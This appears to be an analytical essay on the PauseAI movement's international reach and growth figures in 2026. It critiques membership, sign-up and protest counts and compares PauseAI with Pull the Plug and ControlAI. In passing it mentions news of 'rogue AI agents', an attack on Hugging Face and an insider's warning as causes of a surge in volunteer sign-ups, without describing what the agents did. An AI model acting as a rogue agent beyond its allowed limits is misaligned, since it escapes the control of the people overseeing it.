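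A Kenyan chapter could start conversations by talking about the workers in Nairobi who earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could filter it out of ChatGPT's answers. Kenyans who know about this may well be interested in who controls AI companies, though they might put better pay and working conditions ahead of a limit on training runs. African governments could also matter to a treaty. No African country is close to training a frontier model, so they would lose little directly from a pause, and they make up more than a quarter of the members of the United Nations. Their votes would count for a lot if PauseAI got a treaty open to every country, but for much less if the United States and China negotiated their own.

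There is even less evidence of organizing in Latin America. PauseAI had held demonstrations in Brazil by May 2024, according to t3n, but the organization named no chapter leader anywhere in the region in January 2026. Newspapers there do cover the movement, and Argentina's La Nación, for example, published the AFP report on the protests of 14 November. A reader in Buenos Aires who wanted to help could join one of PauseAI's online teams but might have to start the first local group alone.

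### Asia: the largest gap

In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI was building contacts in Asia and working out how to expand there. They considered chapters and partnerships there among the most valuable work the federation could do in the coming years. They argued that if citizens in all the countries that matter visibly asked for cooperation, it would be harder for either side to claim that the other would never stop.

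The sources don't explain in detail why PauseAI had got no further in Asia, but money was clearly one reason, since new Asian chapters first appear in the $1 million budget. At the salary PauseAI offered in France, directors for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would together cost €135,000 to €180,000 a year before taxes and employer contributions. PauseAI could begin with volunteers, as it did everywhere else, but its volunteers in Europe often came through effective altruism, English-language podcasts or friends. Fewer people in Tokyo or Jakarta are likely to hear about it that way.

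PauseAI announced a group in India, but it made little progress, even though the country seems a natural place for one, with its many English speakers and software engineers. During the campaign around the New Delhi summit, PauseAI apparently had no established Indian chapter to meet the delegates, talk to local journalists or write to the country's politicians.

Organizing in China is much harder. Since 2017, foreign nongovernmental organizations have had to register with the Chinese police and find an official Chinese sponsor before working there. An independent group that called street protests and told people to pressure officials would put its members in danger. PauseAI could talk to the Chinese scientists who have signed international warnings about AI, but they are a small elite, not a substitute for a movement. For now, PauseAI's supporters can mostly address the Chinese government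 from abroad, as they did when they marched to its embassy in Paris.

The democracies around China are more promising. Politicians in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have to win competitive elections, so a well-organized group of voters could influence them in the way da Rui and Fournes describe. Frontier AI also depends on companies there, including TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The two Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and a chapter in Seoul could ask its government to use this as leverage in negotiations. The chapter would do less to convince Americans that China would stop, because South Korea is an American ally and many Americans already expect it to cooperate.

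PauseAI does not seem to have filled this gap by November. Berliner Zeitung reported that the German chapter joined protests on 14 November, which the chapter said took place in 17 cities across six countries. Press reports named only cities in Europe and North America, although the summit that prompted the protests was in Shenzhen.

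## Counting the movement: how much it has grown and what the figures mean

PauseAI has grown a great deal since seven people protested in Brussels in May 2023, but its growth is hard to measure because it has published counts of members, Discord accounts and volunteer applications at different times. Most of the figures also come from PauseAI itself, as is common among campaigns of this kind. When Gates compiled a roundup of grassroots AI safety groups in November 2026, most of the groups wrote their own entries, and nobody checked the claims independently.

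| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly 300, June 2023 | More than 600, September 2025 | A Euronews reporter, then PauseAI; no definition of a member |
| Discord accounts | About 800, around the start of 2024 | – | Meindertsma, in an interview |
| Supporters and volunteers | – | "Thousands", mid-2026 | Da Rui and Fournes, without a definition |
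| Paying members | – | More than 100 in France, mid-2026 | Da Rui and Fournes |
| Countries with a protest | 9 or 13, May 2024 | – | La Tribune named cities in 9; PauseAI counts 13 |
| National groups | 15, late 2025 | More than 15, mid-2026; 17 countries, October 2026 | PauseAI, except for the last figure, from Formosa Deportiva |
| Chapters with a named leader | 10, January 2026 | – | PauseAI's website, leaving out PauseAI US |
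| Local groups | – | 10 new ones in France, December 2025 to mid-2026 | Da Rui and Fournes |
| Volunteer applications | About 200 a month, mid-2026 | About 100 a week after July; 681 in one week of September 2026 | Da Rui and Fournes, then Formosa Deportiva |
| PauseCon attendance | About 60, June 2025 | About 80, February 2026; 107, September 2026 | PauseAI; the last figure is from the event page |
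| London protests | Fewer than 50, before mid-2025 | About 300 with Pull the Plug, February 2026; "hundreds" or about 1,000, November 2026 | PauseAI UK, then Transformer, then two news agencies |
| Paris protests | Fewer than 10, May 2024 | About 100, November 2026 | La Tribune, then the chapter's director |
| Berlin rallies | 20 to 30, September 2026 | About 90, November 2026 | Reporters, then the chapter |
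| Prague events | 8, at the first | A few dozen at most, August 2026 | Sedlák |

PauseAI almost certainly did not shrink between early 2024 and September 2025, even though the first two rows show a fall from 800 to 600. The 800 were Discord accounts, which anyone can open and never use again, while the 600 were "members", a term that presumably meant something more, although PauseAI did not explain what.

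The count of countries has a similar problem. A protest takes a few people and one afternoon, so PauseAI could hold protests in 13 countries in 2024 without having lasting groups in all of them. It says a larger round of protests in February 2025 added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but a year later, of those two countries, it named a chapter leader only for Kenya. Even a lasting group has no obvious starting date. The Czech chapter was already growing during 2025, but Sedlák reports that it has formally existed only since December of that year.

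If the figures of 15 and 17 cover the same kind of group, PauseAI gained only about two countries in a year when it hired professional staff and AI became much bigger news. That would be slow, but it would not mean the movement had stalled, since ten new local groups in France do not add a country. PauseAI seems to have grown more within its existing countries than by entering new ones, but it has published no worldwide total of local groups that could confirm this.

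Turnout is the most useful measure in the table, because outsiders can check it. But in Paris and Berlin, reporters supplied the low early figures and the chapters supplied the higher later ones, so growth may look somewhat faster than it was. PauseCon's growth also depends on which early figure is used. Attendance rose by almost 80% between the first conference and the third if the first drew about 60 people, but by 11% if it drew the 96 listed on the event's own page.

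### How large the surge was

The weekly sign-up figures come from an English-language article that Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website, published in October 2026. The article seems to be a copy of a Guardian report, since srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* ("Young people want to put an end to artificial intelligence") credits the same figures to that newspaper. The Croatian article also changed the meaning of the highest figure by reporting that the number of volunteers had risen to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, a number readers could easily mistake for the size of the whole organization.

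With an average month of 4.35 weeks, the figures compare as follows:

| Period in 2026 | Figure as reported | Monthly rate | Multiple of the rate before the summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summer | About 200 a month | 200 | 1 |
| After the attack on Hugging Face | About 100 a week | 435 | 2.2 |
| Week of Coxon's warning | 681 in a week | 2,960, had it lasted a month | 15 |

Formosa Deportiva describes the rise to 100 a week as a doubling, which implies an earlier rate of about 50 a week, or roughly 220 a month. This is close to the 200 a month that da Rui and Fournes gave in June, so "sign-ups" and "applications to volunteer" are probably the same thing. The match does not independently confirm either figure, because PauseAI was presumably the source of both.

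The article also mentions a fourfold jump in sign-ups as news about rogue AI agents broke in August and September. The average over the two months comes close to that, although neither weekly figure is four times the earlier rate. If PauseAI received 681 sign-ups in one week and 100 in each of the others, the total over those 8.7 weeks would be about 1,450, or 725 a month, which is 3.6 times the earlier rate. An exactly fourfold increase would require about 120 in each ordinary week. The claim is therefore reasonable as a two-month average, but it does not describe a new permanent level. PauseAI does not seem to have published weekly figures for October or November, so it is unclear how far sign-ups fell back.

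### What caused it

The timing suggests that the news caused most of the surge. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning, and these probably brought in some people directly. But the Berlin rally that month drew only 20 or 30 people, so protests of that size can hardly explain hundreds of extra sign-ups.

Other groups gained recruits from the same events. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender quoted in the article, had never taken direct action before she joined Pull the Plug. She signed up after a summer of growing alarm, first about the OpenAI agents and then about Coxon's warning. This is one person's account, but it shows more clearly than the totals how the second incident reached people whom the first had already frightened. Sign-ups in the week of Coxon's warning may therefore partly reflect what happened in July.

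Joseph Miller also noticed a change when he handed out leaflets outside Brixton tube station in London. Somebody came up to talk every few minutes, and he called it the easiest leafleting the chapter had ever done. People mentioned children losing the ability to think for themselves at school and careless AI-assisted work at the office. Young people were more likely to talk about AI killing everyone. The news had evidently made strangers more willing to talk, but many of them were still worried about things PauseAI doesn't campaign on.

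Fournes drew a much bigger conclusion, that "a large fraction of the world population" was waking up. The 681 sign-ups, spread over 17 countries at an average of 40 each, do not support that, though surveys might.

### From an application to an active volunteer

PauseAI would need two more numbers to turn applications into an estimate of its strength: the share of applicants who become active, and how long they stay. If all three numbers hold steady for long enough, then

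active volunteers = applications per month × share who become active × average months they stay.

If 10% of 200 monthly applicants became active and stayed for six months, PauseAI would have about 120 active volunteers at any time. If 25% became active and stayed for a year, it would have 600. Either is possible, and PauseAI has published neither the share nor the length of stay. If 10% of the 681 people who signed up during the September surge, in the week of Coxon's warning, became active, they would add 68 active volunteers, most of whom might be gone by the spring.

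Da Rui and Fournes say that people who come in through recursive organizing tend to stay because they get clearly bounded work of their own. The claim is plausible, but they give no figures, and it may not hold for people who signed up after reading a frightening headline. Many of them probably knew nobody in PauseAI, so they lacked the personal ties that helped Freedom Summer applicants follow through.

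The application figures can also leave out growth. Formosa Deportiva quotes Fournes as saying that many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give far more of their time. A volunteer who goes from two hours a week to ten adds as much work as four newcomers giving two hours each, and is already trained, but the extra hours do not appear in any sign-up total.

The rows of the table also overlap, so they can't be added together. A student in Lyon who joined the Discord server, applied to volunteer, paid dues to the French chapter and marched in Paris would be in four of the counts. The "thousands of supporters and volunteers" might include people who have only signed a petition. PauseAI's petition for the summit in India had almost 5,000 signatures by May 2026, enough to reach "thousands" without counting any active volunteers.

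PauseAI has no participation figures from before its first Activoice campaign, in February 2026. By mid-2026 it was setting up a contact database to log whom it had approached and who had responded. It could use the database to find out how many of the people who joined in the week of Coxon's warning had attended a meeting within a month, and how many were still active after six months. It could do the same for people who had applied in the spring, before the incidents. If the two groups stayed at similar rates, PauseAI would have much better reason to expect lasting growth from the next shock.

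### Pull the Plug, ControlAI and a Scottish charity

Pull the Plug had about 300 members in October 2026, roughly nine months after its launch, most of them aged 20 to 40. PauseAI claimed twice as many a year earlier, but it had taken more than two years to reach that number and had groups in many countries. Pull the Plug's members may also do more, since the group asks them to disrupt industry events in person. Fournes calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive". They may well reduce public support, but they do not seem to have stopped the group from recruiting. Pull the Plug also has money from an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry, and nobody can compare what the two groups spent to recruit each member without knowing how much the donor gave.

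ControlAI measures its success mainly by how many politicians support it. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports ControlAI's claim that more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties back its call for stronger safeguards on advanced AI. PauseAI UK is much smaller, but it got more than 60 politicians to sign its 2025 letter to Google DeepMind, which asked for less than ControlAI does. The CeSIA commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay thought, but wasn't sure, that ControlAI's newsletter had 100,000 subscribers, and took this as a sign that other organizations attract public support more easily.

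Fournes answered that ControlAI's budget was about ten times PauseAI's. He also said that some prominent people, including Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. If so, a list of famous signatories will understate how many experts agree with PauseAI. He also argued that PauseAI's organizing goes deeper than collecting names, but this needs evidence, and PauseAI has so far published mostly sign-ups and signatures too.

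The most striking growth figure in the October article comes from a third group, Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a hundred-year-old charity best known for defending green belt land. It said its list of supporters had grown from 400 to 4,000 during its work on data centres. Developers plan at least 21 of them in Scotland, and a building planned for a nearby field is much easier to organize against than a training run on another continent. At least some of the charity's supporters do more than sign up; they study cooling systems and the power grid and file freedom of information requests.

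### Would ten times the money build a large movement?

Fournes's forecast of a large, "aligned" movement in under two years depends heavily on what "large" means. If it means ten times the present size, PauseAI would have to double about every seven months. Its membership took 27 months to double, if the counts of June 2023 and September 2025 are comparable. The London protests grew faster. Even if PauseAI brought only half of the 300 marchers in February 2026, its turnout had tripled in less than a year.

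PauseAI UK's goal of 20 volunteers in every constituency, or 13,000 people, is more demanding. If 10% of applicants became active and stayed for a year, the chapter would need almost 11,000 applications a month to maintain that number, more than three times the worldwide rate in the week of Coxon's warning. If 30% became active and stayed for two years, it would need about 1,800 a month, which is still nine times the whole movement's monthly total before the summer.

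Other movements have grown this fast. Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone in August 2018, thirteen months before Fridays for Future's huge protests in Germany. But that movement did not begin with a large budget, and its audience had been hearing about climate change for decades.

Da Rui and Fournes think this kind of growth will take more than money. They hope that people who worry privately about AI will speak up once others do, in what they call a "preference cascade". They also expect the cause to spread faster once people see it as protecting themselves rather than future generations. The large jump in sign-ups after one insider's warning in September gives the first idea some support. The Scottish charity's growth supports the second, although its supporters were trying to protect the countryside from data centres rather than prevent human extinction.

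Money could still matter a great deal, because PauseAI was already struggling before the summer to take in everyone who arrived. It cannot buy another week like the one in September, but it could pay organizers to call everyone who signs up and find them a local group. If this raised the share of applicants who become active from 10% to 20%, it would add as many active volunteers as doubling the number of applications.

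It would also take time. Even Gates, who argues that grassroots groups need money urgently, notes that turning money into impact is slow. The policy director post, for example, was still empty in mid-2026, though possibly because the money ran short. If PauseAI spent the first six months of a larger budget on hiring, the new organizers would have about eighteen months left to meet Fournes's deadline.

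Fournes's confidence of more than 80% therefore seems too high for an organization that does not yet know how many of its volunteers stay. PauseAI seems more likely to become several times larger than to stay "aligned" while doing so. Many new members in Australia already care more about other AI issues than about extinction, and the people who are easiest to recruit quickly are probably those worried about jobs, schools or a nearby data centre.
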